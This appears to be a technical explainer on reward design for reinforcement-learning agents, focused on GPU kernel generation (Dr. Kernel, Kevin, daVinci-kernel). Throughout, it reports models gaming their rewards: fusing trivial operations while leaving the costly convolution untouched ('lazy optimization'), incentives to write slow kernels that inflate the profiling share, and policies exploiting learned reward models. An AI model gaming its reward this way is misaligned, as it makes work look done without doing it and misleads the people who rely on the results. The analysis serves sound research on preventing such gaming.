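# Rewarding AI agents for working on the part of a problem that matters

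## What outcome rewards leave out

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in several steps, running code or using other tools. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts each task many times, a program scores the final results, and training makes the behaviour behind the better scores more likely. A score that depends only on the final result, such as the number of tests passed or the speedup reached, is an outcome reward. It doesn't measure which parts of the problem the agent worked on. Some researchers now add a second signal to training, called process-attribution rewards, to fill that gap.

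Take an invented program that needs 100 milliseconds (ms) to run, 90 of them in part A and 10 in part B. An engineer who deletes B altogether brings the running time down to 90 ms, a 1.11-fold speedup. An engineer who merely doubles the speed of A brings it down to 55 ms, which is 1.82-fold. The rule behind both figures is Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl presented in 1967. If a part takes up a fraction p of the running time and becomes s times faster, the speedup S of the whole program is

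S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

For B, p is 0.1. Deleting B is equivalent to letting s grow without limit, so p/s goes to zero and S = 1/0.9 = 1.11. For A, p is 0.9 and s is 2, so S = 1/(0.1 + 0.45) = 1.82. No improvement to B can raise S above 1.11, and making A just one eighth faster is enough to reach that value.

If an agent takes the engineer's place and is rewarded whenever the tests pass and the program runs faster than before, both edits earn the same reward. If B is easier to improve, the agent will learn to improve B, a habit that Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) call lazy optimization in *Dr. Kernel*. Making the reward proportional to the speedup helps, but less than one might expect, because of how training compares attempts.

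### How training from outcomes works

In reinforcement learning, the model acts as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. For a language model, the basic actions are tokens, the word fragments that make up its text and commands. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy. When the rollout ends, a checker computes its reward. A raw reward is hard to interpret because a 1.2-fold speedup may be excellent on one program and poor on another, so training methods subtract a baseline. The result is called the advantage. Training raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of actions with a negative one.

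A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), takes its baseline from the policy's other attempts. As the Chinese company DeepSeek described it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the policy produces a group of rollouts for the same task, and rollout i with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in the rollout then receives this one number. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves that this follows from the method's assumptions. If all the reward arrives at the end, the reward still to come is the same at every token. The baseline is also the same at every token because it is set for the task as a whole, so the reward minus the baseline cannot depend on a token's position.

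Suppose, as a worked example, that eight rollouts try to speed up the 100 ms program, that the reward is 1 for a speedup of at least 1.5 and 0 otherwise, and that two of them succeed. The mean reward is 0.25. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. One of the successes went like this:

| Step | What the agent did | Effect on running time | Advantage |
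|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Measured where the time goes | None directly, but it pointed to A | +0.75 |
| 2 | Read the code of A | None directly, but step 4 needed it | +0.75 |
| 3 | Reworded the log messages in B | None | +0.75 |
| 4 | Replaced a slow loop in A | Nearly all of the gain | +0.75 |
| 5 | Ran the tests | None | +0.75 |

Step 3 was useless, but training reinforces it as much as step 4. Over many rollouts, this error should average out. If the rewording appears in one of the two successes and three of the six failures, its weights add up to 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0. But if it happens to appear in both successes and only two of the failures, the sum is 1.5 − 0.5 = +1, and the agent learns a useless habit.

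Long tasks leave more room for such accidents. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment (dividing responsibility for a result among the steps that produced it), puts typical agent rollouts at 10 to more than 100 turns. In one set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Choosing the right programming interface and formatting the output get the same credit there, and one wrong tool call at turn 3 lowers the credit for dozens of sound actions after it. *ProAS* (2026), a proposal for training agents over many turns, calls this the "dilemma of uniform credit assignment".

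Averaging does not fix another weakness, which is that each rollout is compared only with the others in its group. If four rollouts all trim B and reach speedups of 1.02, 1.05, 1.08 and 1.11, and the reward is the speedup itself, the best one gets an advantage of about +1.3. Four rollouts that worked on A and reached 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.1 would get the same four advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. So a policy that never works on A still receives a strong signal to become better at trimming B.

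### What a process-attribution reward measures

A process-attribution reward scores whether the agent worked on the part of the problem that determines the result. Trainers either add it to the outcome reward or use it to give different steps of a rollout different advantages. It cannot produce an attempt that the policy never makes, and if all the rollouts in a group score equally low on it, it doesn't distinguish between them either. It does change the ranking when one rollout makes a correct but modest improvement to A, say from 90 ms to 85 ms. The outcome reward ranks that rollout, a 1.05-fold speedup, below one that cleanly deletes B, while a score for working on the dominant part ranks it above.

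Rewarding an agent for working on the part that matters is different from using a process reward model, which is trained to score the intermediate steps of a solution. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines such a model as one that estimates whether a step is useful or correct, typically by outputting the probability that step t is correct given the task and the steps so far. Process reward models have worked well in mathematics, where *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that reward models trained on step-by-step labels clearly outperformed those trained on outcomes, regardless of the amount of data. But a step can be correct without being important. An agent that tidies up B may make no mistakes, and a perfect judge of correctness would then give it full marks for work worth at most 1.11. A first attempt to restructure A may contain an error even though A is the right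 part to work on.

The distinction between process rewards and credit assignment is less clear than those examples suggest. Zhang regards process reward models as one form of credit assignment, since scoring the steps amounts to dividing the final reward among them. Which steps get credit depends on what the score measures. If it measures the chance of success from the current position, running the tests in step 5 above scores very high because the job is almost done by then, even though the step changes nothing. If it measures the change in that chance, step 5 scores about zero and step 4 gets the credit, which is effectively attribution. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that the advantage function of any policy, which measures the change, can serve as an optimal process reward, while the corresponding measure of the level can lead training to a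 worse policy.

If a reward is based on the quantity of effort, an agent can earn it by working on a part of the problem that doesn't matter, since this also increases easily counted measures such as tokens written, tools called and minutes spent. Longer answers may well accompany success even when length isn't rewarded. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes answers growing steadily longer during training although the reward covered only correctness and format.

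### Three families of signal

The most direct signal is a share of a measured quantity, such as running time. Liu and colleagues divide the time spent in the code that the model wrote by the total running time on the graphics processor. If an agent rewrites A so that it takes 45 ms, its code accounts for 45 of the remaining 55 ms, or 82%. If it rewrites B to take 5 ms, the share is 5 of 95 ms, or about 5%. Measuring this requires a profiler, a tool that records how long each piece of a program runs. A trainer who already times the program can usually add one with little extra work.

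A step's share of the total time is misleading when steps run in parallel. Suppose an agent runs a 40-second search and a 10-second search at the same time, then spends 20 seconds writing up both, so the answer takes 60 seconds. Halving the long search would save 20 seconds, but dropping the short one would save only money. The time saved depends on whether a step is on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that each wait for the one before. *LAMaS* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) trains a system of several agents on this basis. For each operation, it divides the length of the longest chain through that operation by the total time, then scales the penalty for slowness by the result, so operations on the critical path carry the full penalty. This requires a dependency graph that records how long each step took and which steps it waited for.

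Many tasks have neither a running time worth dividing nor a clear graph. When an agent looks for a bug or plans an experiment, the natural measure of each decision is its counterfactual importance, or how much the expected result would change if the decision were different. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a method of this type. The trainer runs the agent onward several times from the beginning of a stretch of work and several times from its end, then credits the stretch with the difference between the two success rates. *CARL* (2025) goes further and updates the policy only on actions taken at the critical points.

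Such methods must go back to an earlier point and rerun the agent from there, or use a simulator instead. For Zhang, feeding the earlier text into the model again is not enough, because that does not restore the files, web pages or databases that the agent had changed by then. It can also be impossible to tell from a log of text, actions and results alone whether an action helped or harmed.

### The case for outcomes alone

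The simplest argument against rewarding the process is that people want the result, and any other measure is a stand-in that can differ from it. Economists weigh the same argument when they study how to reward employees. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that maximizing a process reward is safe only if the actions with the best total process reward also have the best outcomes. Where the two measures rank a pair of actions in opposite orders, the policy that is optimal for the process reward is worse at the task. Potential-based shaping adds intermediate rewards without that risk. It gives each situation a score and rewards changes in that score, so the intermediate rewards cancel along the way. A plain bonus for a high share of the running time doesn't work this way.

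Rewarding only results can also improve a model greatly. DeepSeek's model went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, with no reward for any particular way of reasoning.

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore More, Drift Less* that outcome rewards look weak for agents because the usual training has two faults: it samples too few rollouts per task, and it makes many updates on a small pool of tasks, so the policy drifts until its attempts become too alike. With a pass-or-fail reward, the policy learns from a group of rollouts only if the group contains both successes and failures. For n independent rollouts with success rate p, the probability of this is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. On a task that the policy solves 5% of the time, that is 34% with 8 rollouts and 81% with 32. Using groups of 32 and several measures against drift, they raised an open 14-billion-parameter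 model from 32.4% to 83.2% on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps by writing code. Cutting the groups to 8 lowered the score by 16.4 points. Splitting each batch of rollouts over two successive updates, so that the second update learns from attempts by a slightly older policy, lowered it by 17.4. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed, instead of only full success, lowered it by 1.8, but with a single run per variant that could be chance.

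Jia and colleagues support the same side with a proof that learning from total rewards is statistically no harder than learning from step-by-step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. Those factors can still be large. In their bound, the error grows with the number of steps to the power 1.5 and shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, so going from 8 steps to 64 multiplies the rollouts needed for the same guarantee by 512. The bound may be loose, and fewer rollouts may be enough in practice. The theorem also assumes that the data cover the actions a good policy would take. The agent that only ever trims B violates that assumption, and sampling more rollouts from it helps only if some of them include work on A.

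Agents can also game a reward, raising it without achieving what it was meant to measure. DeepSeek did not use trained outcome or step reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. *RLVP* (2026) describes most learned step rewards as fragile under optimization pressure. A profiler's measurement is harder to game than a neural network's score, but a policy can still learn to do it.

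Extra signals also take computing time, which papers do not always count. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted it across 1,668 training runs on six small models. The paper tested a reward that scores each segment of a mathematical solution by sampling continuations from it, which is close to the counterfactual family. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this reward beat outcome-only GRPO by 1.5 points after the same number of updates. But the continuations made up 91% of all tokens generated, so the same token budget allowed only 50 updates instead of 584, and the model finished 14.3 points behind. With equal training time, it finished 7.8 points behind. In a separate comparison at equal updates, weighting the step reward heavily lowered the score by 12.4 points, even though the reward still pointed in almost exactly the right direction.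 These experiments used small models writing short solutions, with no tools and no long search for the right place to work, and a profiler would add far less computation. Still, given this result, anyone proposing a reward that depends on rerunning should show that it improves training enough to justify the extra computation.

Some evidence favors outcome rewards. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why a model that learns only to predict whether a solution is right may come to track faulty steps without being taught to. But the explanation relies on a tight link between correct steps and a good result, and tidying up B is a series of correct steps with a poor result. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), data analysis agents trained only on outcomes stopped improving after about 200 training steps, as their attempts became too alike,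 while agents trained with added step scores kept improving and finished ahead on both benchmarks. Those scores came from a process reward model, so the experiment is evidence against relying on outcomes alone, but it doesn't show that attribution is the right thing to add.

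## Rewarding code by its share of the running time

A graphics processor (GPU) runs an AI model as a series of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation or several merged ones. Fast kernels make models cheaper to train and use, but few engineers can write them, so several groups have trained language models to do it. The usual benchmark is KernelBench, which has 250 tasks. In each task, the language model gets a short program written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and must write a faster version with the same outputs. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, and Level 3 has 50 larger networks.

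A typical Level 2 program begins with one slow operation, often a convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across an image or volume. A few fast operations follow, such as setting negative values to zero. If each of these runs separately, it reads the whole array from memory and writes it back. Fusion, which merges several operations into one kernel, avoids most of that traffic. The benchmark does not require a model to rewrite the slow operation. The KernelBench prompt that *POLCA* (2026) reprints gives the model "complete freedom to choose the set of operators you want to replace".

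### Fusing the easy part

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write kernels in CUDA, the programming language for Nvidia's GPUs. A correct kernel earned a reward of 0.3 plus its speedup over PyTorch. On Level 2 tasks, the model fused only the simple operations and left the convolution, the operation worth optimizing, in PyTorch. The team treated this as reward hacking and gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators.

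Under that ban, the model had to write convolutions itself, and sometimes this produced faster code. On one task, a three-dimensional convolution followed by three operations that take little time, its first kernel was 1.06 times as fast as PyTorch. In the third turn, it changed the loop order, and the speedup fell to 0.61. In the seventh, it fixed the size of the weight grid in advance so the compiler could unroll the innermost loops, and the speedup rose to 1.93. The hard part can therefore be worth attempting, though a large speedup may take several turns.

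Liu and colleagues saw the same behaviour without a ban and measured it with two scores. Fast@1 is the percentage of sampled kernels that are correct and at least as fast as the PyTorch program. Fast@1.2 raises the speed threshold to 1.2 times that of PyTorch. On Level 2, Fast@1 kept rising during training, while Fast@1.2 stalled after about 100 steps. AutoTriton, an earlier model trained only for correctness, also had a gap between the two scores, with 30.6% on Fast@1 and 9.2% on Fast@1.2. About 70% of its correct kernels that were at least as fast as PyTorch therefore fell short of a 1.2-fold speedup.

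The reward itself may explain why a model would do this. Suppose a correct kernel gets a reward of 1 plus its speedup, the formula Liu and colleagues used before they added a profile signal. A lazy kernel that always works and leaves the running time unchanged gets 2.0. A kernel with a 1.2-fold speedup gets 2.2 when it works and nothing when it fails, so it must work about 91% of the time to match the lazy kernel's average reward. A small model is unlikely to write convolution kernels that reliably.

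When Baronio and colleagues gave correctness a weight of 1 in the reward, the reward levelled off and then fell, because the model concentrated on correct kernels and explored speed less. With a weight of 0, the reward also levelled off. They settled on 0.3, which lowers the break-even rate in the calculation above from 91% to 87%. Liu and colleagues used a weight of 1, with different models and several turns per rollout, so part of the stall they saw may come from that choice.

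### How Dr. Kernel pays for coverage

In *Dr. Kernel*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Liu and colleagues trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to write kernels in Triton, a Python-like language for GPU programming. The models first learned by imitation from 8,000 five-turn solutions that OpenAI's GPT-5 had produced. Reinforcement learning followed, with 16 rollouts per task and up to three turns per rollout. Each turn goes as follows:

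1. The model writes a complete program, given the task and everything that happened in earlier turns.
2. KernelGym, the training environment, runs the program on a GPU and compares its outputs with those of the PyTorch version. It also rejects programs in which no Triton kernel actually runs.
3. If the outputs match, KernelGym times the program, and a profiler records how long each kernel took.
4. The model receives the timings and a summary of the profile, or an error message, and tries again.

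The reward for a turn is

R = C + C × speedup + C × PR

C is 1 for a correct program and 0 otherwise. The speedup is relative to the PyTorch program and capped at 3 so that a timing glitch cannot produce a huge reward. PR, the profiling ratio or profile share, is the fraction of the new program's GPU time spent in kernels the model wrote.

Before the reward included PR, the model could already read the profile in step 4 but lazy optimization still persisted, so showing the model where the time went was apparently not enough to prevent it.

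PR considerably lowers the success rate the ambitious kernel needs to break even. If the ambitious kernel covers 86% of the running time and the lazy one almost none, the ambitious kernel earns a reward of 3.06 when it works, against 2.0 for the lazy one, so it needs to work only 65% of the time.

Training credits each turn with its own reward plus the rewards of all later turns in the rollout. The advantage is this sum minus the average of the same sum across the other rollouts at that turn. Leaving the rollout out of its own baseline removes a bias. Including it, as GRPO does, multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/N for N rollouts. This shrinks the update by about 6% with 16 rollouts, and by half when only two usable rollouts remain at a late turn.

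Adding up the rewards from each turn can itself reward caution. A rollout that submits a lazy kernel three times totals about 6.0. One that fails twice while rewriting everything, then succeeds with a 1.5-fold speedup and full coverage, totals 3.5. If the trainer counted only the best turn, the second rollout would score higher, at 3.5 against 2.0. Baronio and colleagues compared the sum with the maximum, discounting later turns, and found that the sum worked best over eight turns. The maximum did better with fewer turns when they discounted later turns less. Three turns is fairly few, and Liu and colleagues did not try the maximum.

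The second profile signal is a filter. Even with a better reward, lazy samples could still crowd out the others in a batch, so Liu and colleagues keep each sample only with probability

p = clip((PR − 0.3) / 0.1, 0, 1)

where clip turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. A program with a PR of 0.25 never enters the update, one with 0.35 enters it half the time, and one with 0.4 or more always does. The filter doesn't penalize the programs it discards. Training just learns nothing from them. The paper gives no separate rule for incorrect kernels. If they counted as having a PR of zero, the filter would remove every failure, along with whatever the model could learn from it.

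### Testing two explanations for the stall

Before attributing the stall to the reward, Liu and colleagues checked whether unstable training had caused it. The software that samples rollouts and the software that updates the model assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, and the discrepancy can build up until training collapses. Their runs had the usual symptoms, such as large gradients and very high entropy (a measure of how random the model's choices are). So they discarded every sample whose probabilities differed by more than 0.1% on average between the two systems, and every sample containing a token whose probability was at least 10,000 times lower in the training software than in the sampling software.

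This stabilized training but did not raise the maximum Fast@1.2. Adding the profile reward and the filter raised it substantially and made training even more stable. The result favors the explanation that the old reward did not distinguish trivial improvements from important ones.

Two sample programs illustrate the difference. In the lazy one, the model replaced only a summation, and its kernel took 0.014% of the GPU time. In the other, the model's kernels took 86.15%. (The paper is inconsistent about the first figure. A share of 0.014% is a PR of 0.00014, but a caption gives 0.0014, which would be 0.14%. Both are negligible.) The second program still leaves its convolution to cuDNN, Nvidia's library for such operations. That was sensible, because the operations the model fused were the bottleneck. The convolution takes at most 13.85% of the new program's time, and it took an even smaller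 share of the original program's time, since the original was slower overall.

The table gives the main Level 2 results as percentages of sampled kernels. The last two columns use a stricter baseline, in which PyTorch's built-in compiler, torch.compile, has optimized the same PyTorch programs.

| Model | Fast@1 | Fast@1.2 | Fast@1, compiled baseline | Fast@1.2, compiled baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
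| 8B model after imitation only | 8.8 | 5.6 | not reported | not reported |
| AutoTriton | 30.6 | 9.2 | not reported | not reported |
| Dr. Kernel-8B | 46.0 | 20.0 | 20.6 | 0.8 |
| Dr. Kernel-14B | 49.2 | 25.6 | 23.5 | 1.9 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 50.0 | 26.7 | 20.5 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 | 46.7 | 28.6 | 22.1 | 3.6 |

A 14-billion-parameter model came close to two of the leading models of 2025 when measured against ordinary PyTorch. Its Fast@1.2 rose to 31.6% with more turns at test time, and to 47.8% when the best turn counted instead of the last. It reached only 1.2% on the larger networks of Level 3.

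The signals did not eliminate lazy optimization, however. Reinforcement learning raised the 8B model's Fast@1 by 37.2 points but its Fast@1.2 by only 14.4. The other 22.8 points, about 61% of the gain, came from kernels between 1.0 and 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Among kernels at least as fast as PyTorch, the share that also reached 1.2 times its speed fell from 64% after imitation alone to 43% after training with the profile signals.

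The gains against torch.compile are much smaller. This compiler fuses operations automatically, so the baseline already included much of what Dr. Kernel had learned to do. The 14B model's Fast@1.2 fell from 25.6% to 1.9%. GPT-5 and Claude dropped almost as sharply, so the decline isn't specific to the training method. Liu and colleagues point out that Fast@1 is more meaningful in this comparison because trivial changes rarely beat compiled code, and 23.5% of the 14B model's samples did. But someone who already uses the compiler would get a 1.2-fold speedup from only about one sample in 50.

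### What the ablations leave open

Across the runs shown in the training curves, Liu and colleagues add the correction for instability first, then the profile reward, then the filter. No run has the filter without the reward, and the benchmark results cover only the complete method, so it's hard to tell how much each signal contributed to the final score. The only variation on the filter replaces its soft edge with a hard cutoff at a PR of 0.3. This made the results worse, though they were still better than with neither profile signal.

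Liu and colleagues also did not test simpler remedies, such as a smaller reward for correctness or a ban on PyTorch operations like the one in *Kevin*. The most informative control would be a filter that keeps samples according to their speedup. It would also discard most lazy kernels, so if it worked equally well, the benefit would come from removing weak samples rather than from measuring each kernel's share of the running time.

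### Does the speedup term dominate?

A model could raise PR by writing slow kernels that take up more of the running time. Liu and colleagues argue that this is not a concern because PR cannot exceed 1, so the speedup term "naturally dominates". The worked example below tests that argument with invented timings and programs that do not come from a training run.

A PyTorch program takes 10 ms to run, with 6 ms for a convolution and 4 ms for a chain of simple operations. The model can write a fused kernel that runs the chain in 1 ms. It can also write its own convolution, but this is slower than the original, as are most attempts to beat a well-tuned library.

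| Program | Total time | Speedup | PR | Reward without PR | Reward with PR | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fused chain, library convolution (6 ms) | 7 ms | 1.43 | 0.14 | 2.43 | 2.57 | Discards it |
| Fused chain, own convolution (7 ms) | 8 ms | 1.25 | 1.00 | 2.25 | 3.25 | Keeps it |
| Fused chain, own convolution (16.5 ms) | 17.5 ms | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.57 | 2.57 | Keeps it |

The fastest program takes 7 ms and doesn't change the convolution. The reward ranks it first without PR, but with PR the 8 ms program scores 0.68 higher, and the filter removes the 7 ms program from training. Even a program that takes 17.5 ms, 75% longer than the original, gets the same reward as the fastest one.

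The argument fails because training compares rollouts with each other, so a term's effect depends on how much it differs between them, not on how large it can get. The two faster programs differ by 0.18 in speedup and by 0.86 in PR. Most real kernels also have speedups in a narrow range, whereas PR can easily go from near 0 to 1. Only 2.1% of Dr. Kernel-14B's samples on Level 2 reach a speedup of 2.

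The size of the distortion follows from a short derivation. Let T be the running time of the original program, g the time of the model's kernels, and r the time of the code it left to the library. For a correct program below the speedup cap,

R = 1 + T/(g + r) + g/(g + r)

If the model now rewrites the remaining code too, and its version takes d longer than the library's, the program takes g + r + d and PR becomes 1. The reward goes up whenever

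d < r(g + r) / (T − r)

With T = 10, g = 1 and r = 6, the right side is 42/4 = 10.5 ms. The model gains from replacing a 6 ms library convolution with its own version as long as that version takes less than 16.5 ms, or 2.75 times as long. The more time the library code takes, the more the model can slow the program down and still gain. So the incentive to replace good code is strongest for the operations that take the most time, which library developers have usually tuned most carefully.

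Slowing down a kernel without covering anything new is a different matter. Differentiating the reward with respect to g, with r fixed, gives

dR/dg = (r − T) / (g + r)²

This is negative as long as r, the time taken by the leftover code, is smaller than T, the time taken by the whole original program. That is nearly always true, since the leftover code is part of the original. If the fused chain took 2 ms instead of 1, PR would rise from 0.14 to 0.25, but the speedup would fall from 1.43 to 1.25 and the reward from 2.57 to 2.50. Liu and colleagues are right on this point. The weakness of their reward is in how it guides the choice of which code to cover.

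The first of two exceptions occurs above the speedup cap, where extra speed adds no reward, so padding a kernel can increase the total reward. Suppose a 10 ms program now takes 2.5 ms, of which 1 ms is library code. Slowing the model's kernels until the total reaches 3.33 ms raises PR from 0.6 to 0.7 without reducing the speedup reward. This should be rare, since few kernels exceed the cap.

The filter is a more serious exception because it uses only PR. In the example, it discards the useful rewrite of the chain, which takes 1 ms. If the model had written the same chain so badly that it took 4 ms, no faster than PyTorch, PR would be 4/10 = 0.4 and the filter would always keep that useless rewrite for training.

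One possible repair would be to measure the share as the fraction of the original program's running time taken by the code that the model replaced. The chain would then score 0.4 however fast the new version ran, and it would pass the filter. Replacing the convolution as well would still earn more, at 3.25 against 2.83, so the repair would fix the filter but not the choice of what to cover. It would also require matching each new kernel to the operations it replaced, which is not always easy after fusion.

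It is unclear whether these incentives shaped *Dr. Kernel*. Liu and colleagues saw the model attempt convolutions in Triton during training, as the reward would encourage. They report that small models with limited data couldn't match cuDNN, and that the model turned to fusing the other operations instead. If its convolutions were usually wrong or extremely slow, the reward would have done little to encourage more attempts. A stronger model that can reliably write a correct but mediocre convolution may be more likely to have this problem.

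### Later use of the signal

*daVinci-kernel* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) adopted both the reward and the filter, and added a library of skills, which are short written descriptions of optimization techniques with sample code. A single language model selects up to three skills for a task, writes the kernels, and turns successful rollouts into new skills. The paper's 14B model reached 27.1% on Fast@1.2 at Level 2, compared with 18.1% for the paper's own reproduction of Dr. Kernel-14B.

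Their five ablations concern the skills, the examples for imitation, and which of the three roles take part in training. None removes the profile reward or the filter, so *daVinci-kernel* uses the signal without testing it. The reproduction is more informative. Fu and colleagues report Level 2 results for models of both sizes, after imitation alone and after Dr. Kernel's full training:

| Model (reproduction) | Fast@1 | Fast@1.2 | Fast@1.5 | Fast@2 |
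|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, imitation only | 11.8 | 8.6 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| 8B, Dr. Kernel | 26.8 | 9.4 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| 14B, imitation only | 20.9 | 12.4 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| 14B, Dr. Kernel | 58.5 | 18.1 | 7.5 | 4.1 |

For the 8B model, Fast@1 more than doubled, while Fast@1.2 gained less than a point and the stricter scores fell. The 14B model gained 37.6 points on Fast@1 and 5.7 on Fast@1.2. The profile signals were supposed to prevent this pattern. The original paper reported Fast@1.2 scores of 20.0% for the 8B model and 25.6% for the 14B model, but the reproduction found 9.4% and 18.1%. Differences in set-up may explain part of this gap, because the imitation-only 8B model also scored differently, at 8.6% in the reproduction and 5.6% in the original. Still, the evidence that the signals produce larger speedups looks weaker than in the original paper.

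Results from the version of *daVinci-kernel* without skills support the same conclusion. This version starts from newly prepared imitation data, and the 8B model scored 51.6% on Fast@1 but 16.5% on Fast@1.2. Fu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone finds many speedups but few large ones. Their training set-up follows Dr. Kernel's, so their conclusion applies to reinforcement learning that includes the profile signals.

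The skill library also contains advice that conflicts with the reward. According to one skill, replacing matrix multiplications and convolutions with Triton code is a common cause of slowdowns, so it is better to keep them in the vendor's library and fuse only the fast operations that follow. The 7 ms program in the worked example does this, and the filter would discard it. A new skill enters the library only if it produces a measured speedup that is at least 1.2-fold and also at least 1.2 times the speedup of the rollout's first attempt. This test does not use PR, which may be why such advice survives.

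A high share can also come from deleting expensive work rather than improving it. One Level 2 task runs a convolution and a normalization, takes the minimum of each value and zero, then raises anything below zero back to zero, so every output is zero whatever the input. With the help of a skill, *daVinci-kernel* skipped the convolution and filled the output with zeros, for a 2.0-fold speedup. Dr. Kernel still ran the convolution and reached 1.07. The shortcut is valid for that task, and PR would be high because the zero-filling kernel would account for practically all the remaining GPU time. If a model deleted unnecessary work but left the rest in PyTorch, PR would give it no credit.

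### Bans and thresholds instead

Other groups have responded to the same problem without rewarding code by its share of the running time. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) describes the profile reward and filter as a remedy for fusing only trivial operations, but many later systems follow *Kevin* and forbid the model to leave the work to PyTorch. *MusaCoder* (2026), which trains models for GPUs made by the Chinese company Moore Threads, treats forbidden operations as failures. It gives positive rewards only to fully correct kernels that do all the computation themselves. *LEAP* (Li, Chen and Tang, 2026) also prohibits library implementations, but it ranks the rollouts of a task by how few turns each needed to produce a working kernel, so speed doesn't enter the reward.

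Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation*, enforce their ban before any code runs. A program parses the submission and rejects it if the main function does more than call the model's kernel, allocate memory and rearrange arrays. Their reward covers compilation, correctness and speed, but not the kernel's share of the running time. As a baseline, they trained a 30-billion-parameter model with Dr. Kernel's method for Huawei's Ascend chips. Of 100 Level 2 tasks, that model solved 12 correctly, 4 of them at least as fast as PyTorch and 3 with a 1.2-fold speedup. Their own method's figures were 35, 7 and 3. It started from a different model, so this is not a clean comparison of rewards, but it does show that training with a ban can produce many more correct kernels without producing more that reach a 1.2-fold speedup.

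A ban amounts to requiring a PR close to 1. It prevents lazy optimization by definition and is easier to check than a profile. But in the worked example it would reject the 7 ms program and accept the one that takes 17.5 ms. That may be acceptable if the aim is to teach a model to write every kind of kernel, or if a new chip has no good library yet. If the aim is the fastest program, a ban has a stricter form of the share reward's weakness.

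Another option is to change the outcome reward. *CUDA Agent* (2026) rewards a model for beating ordinary PyTorch and then for beating torch.compile. A trivial fusion rarely passes the second milestone, so the reward discourages it without prescribing which operations the model must write. It also avoids penalizing the 7 ms program if the compiled version is slower than that. But a model too weak to beat the compiler never gets the higher reward and learns nothing from it. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), which trains models for AMD's GPUs over up to three turns, also relies on compilation, correctness and measured speed without a share term.

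### Using the share to choose the work

All these rewards measure one benchmark task at a time, and the kernel a model improves may take up little of a real application's running time. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) profiled seven workloads, including language models, image networks and recommendation systems. The share of running time that generated kernels could address ranged from 8.9% to 58.2%, depending on the type of application rather than the model that wrote the kernels. If an operation takes 3% of the running time, making it 1.235 times as fast saves only about 0.6% of the total, even if the kernel has a PR of 1 on the corresponding benchmark task.

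The share can also guide an agent before it writes any code. *AutoKernel* (2026) profiles a complete program and puts each kernel's share of GPU time into Amdahl's law to decide which kernel to improve first. This guides a search, and no training takes place. Since the share is measured before the work begins, the agent cannot raise it by writing slow code or by taking over operations that were already fast. The system moves on to the next kernel after five failed changes in a row, after two hours, once it has doubled the kernel's speed, or once the kernel reaches 90% of the GPU's peak performance. The last rule accounts for headroom, the time that could still be saved on the given hardware, which the share does not measure.

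## Why a large share of the time need not mean a large possible gain

A part's share of the running time sets an upper limit on what an agent can save there, but the achievable saving may be far smaller. That saving is the part's headroom:

headroom = current time − best achievable time

In the worked example from the previous section, a 10 ms program spends 6 ms in a convolution and 4 ms in a chain that fusion can cut to 1 ms. If the library's convolution is already within 5% of what the hardware allows, improving it can save at most 0.3 ms, even though it takes 60% of the time. Fusing the chain saves 3 ms, so an agent should start there, despite the chain's smaller share of the time.

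A part's headroom still depends on its share of the time. If a part takes a fraction p of the total time T, and its best achievable time is a fraction e of its current time, its headroom is p × (1 − e) × T. That gives 0.6 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.3 ms for the convolution and 0.4 × 0.75 × 10 = 3 ms for the chain. A profiler measures p and T, but e is harder to find because it depends on a program that nobody has written yet.

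### A limit set by the hardware

The usual way to estimate the best achievable time is the roofline model, which Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published in 2009. A kernel has to do arithmetic and move data to and from memory. At best the two overlap completely, so the slower one determines the time:

minimum time = max(operations / peak arithmetic speed, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

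In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia apply this formula to a matrix multiplication followed by an addition. The kernel must move about 126 megabytes and perform about 54 billion operations, or about 427 per byte. Nvidia's B200 processor moves 8 terabytes per second, so moving the data alone would take about 0.016 ms. The arithmetic takes longer, so it sets the limit, which is 0.06 ms.

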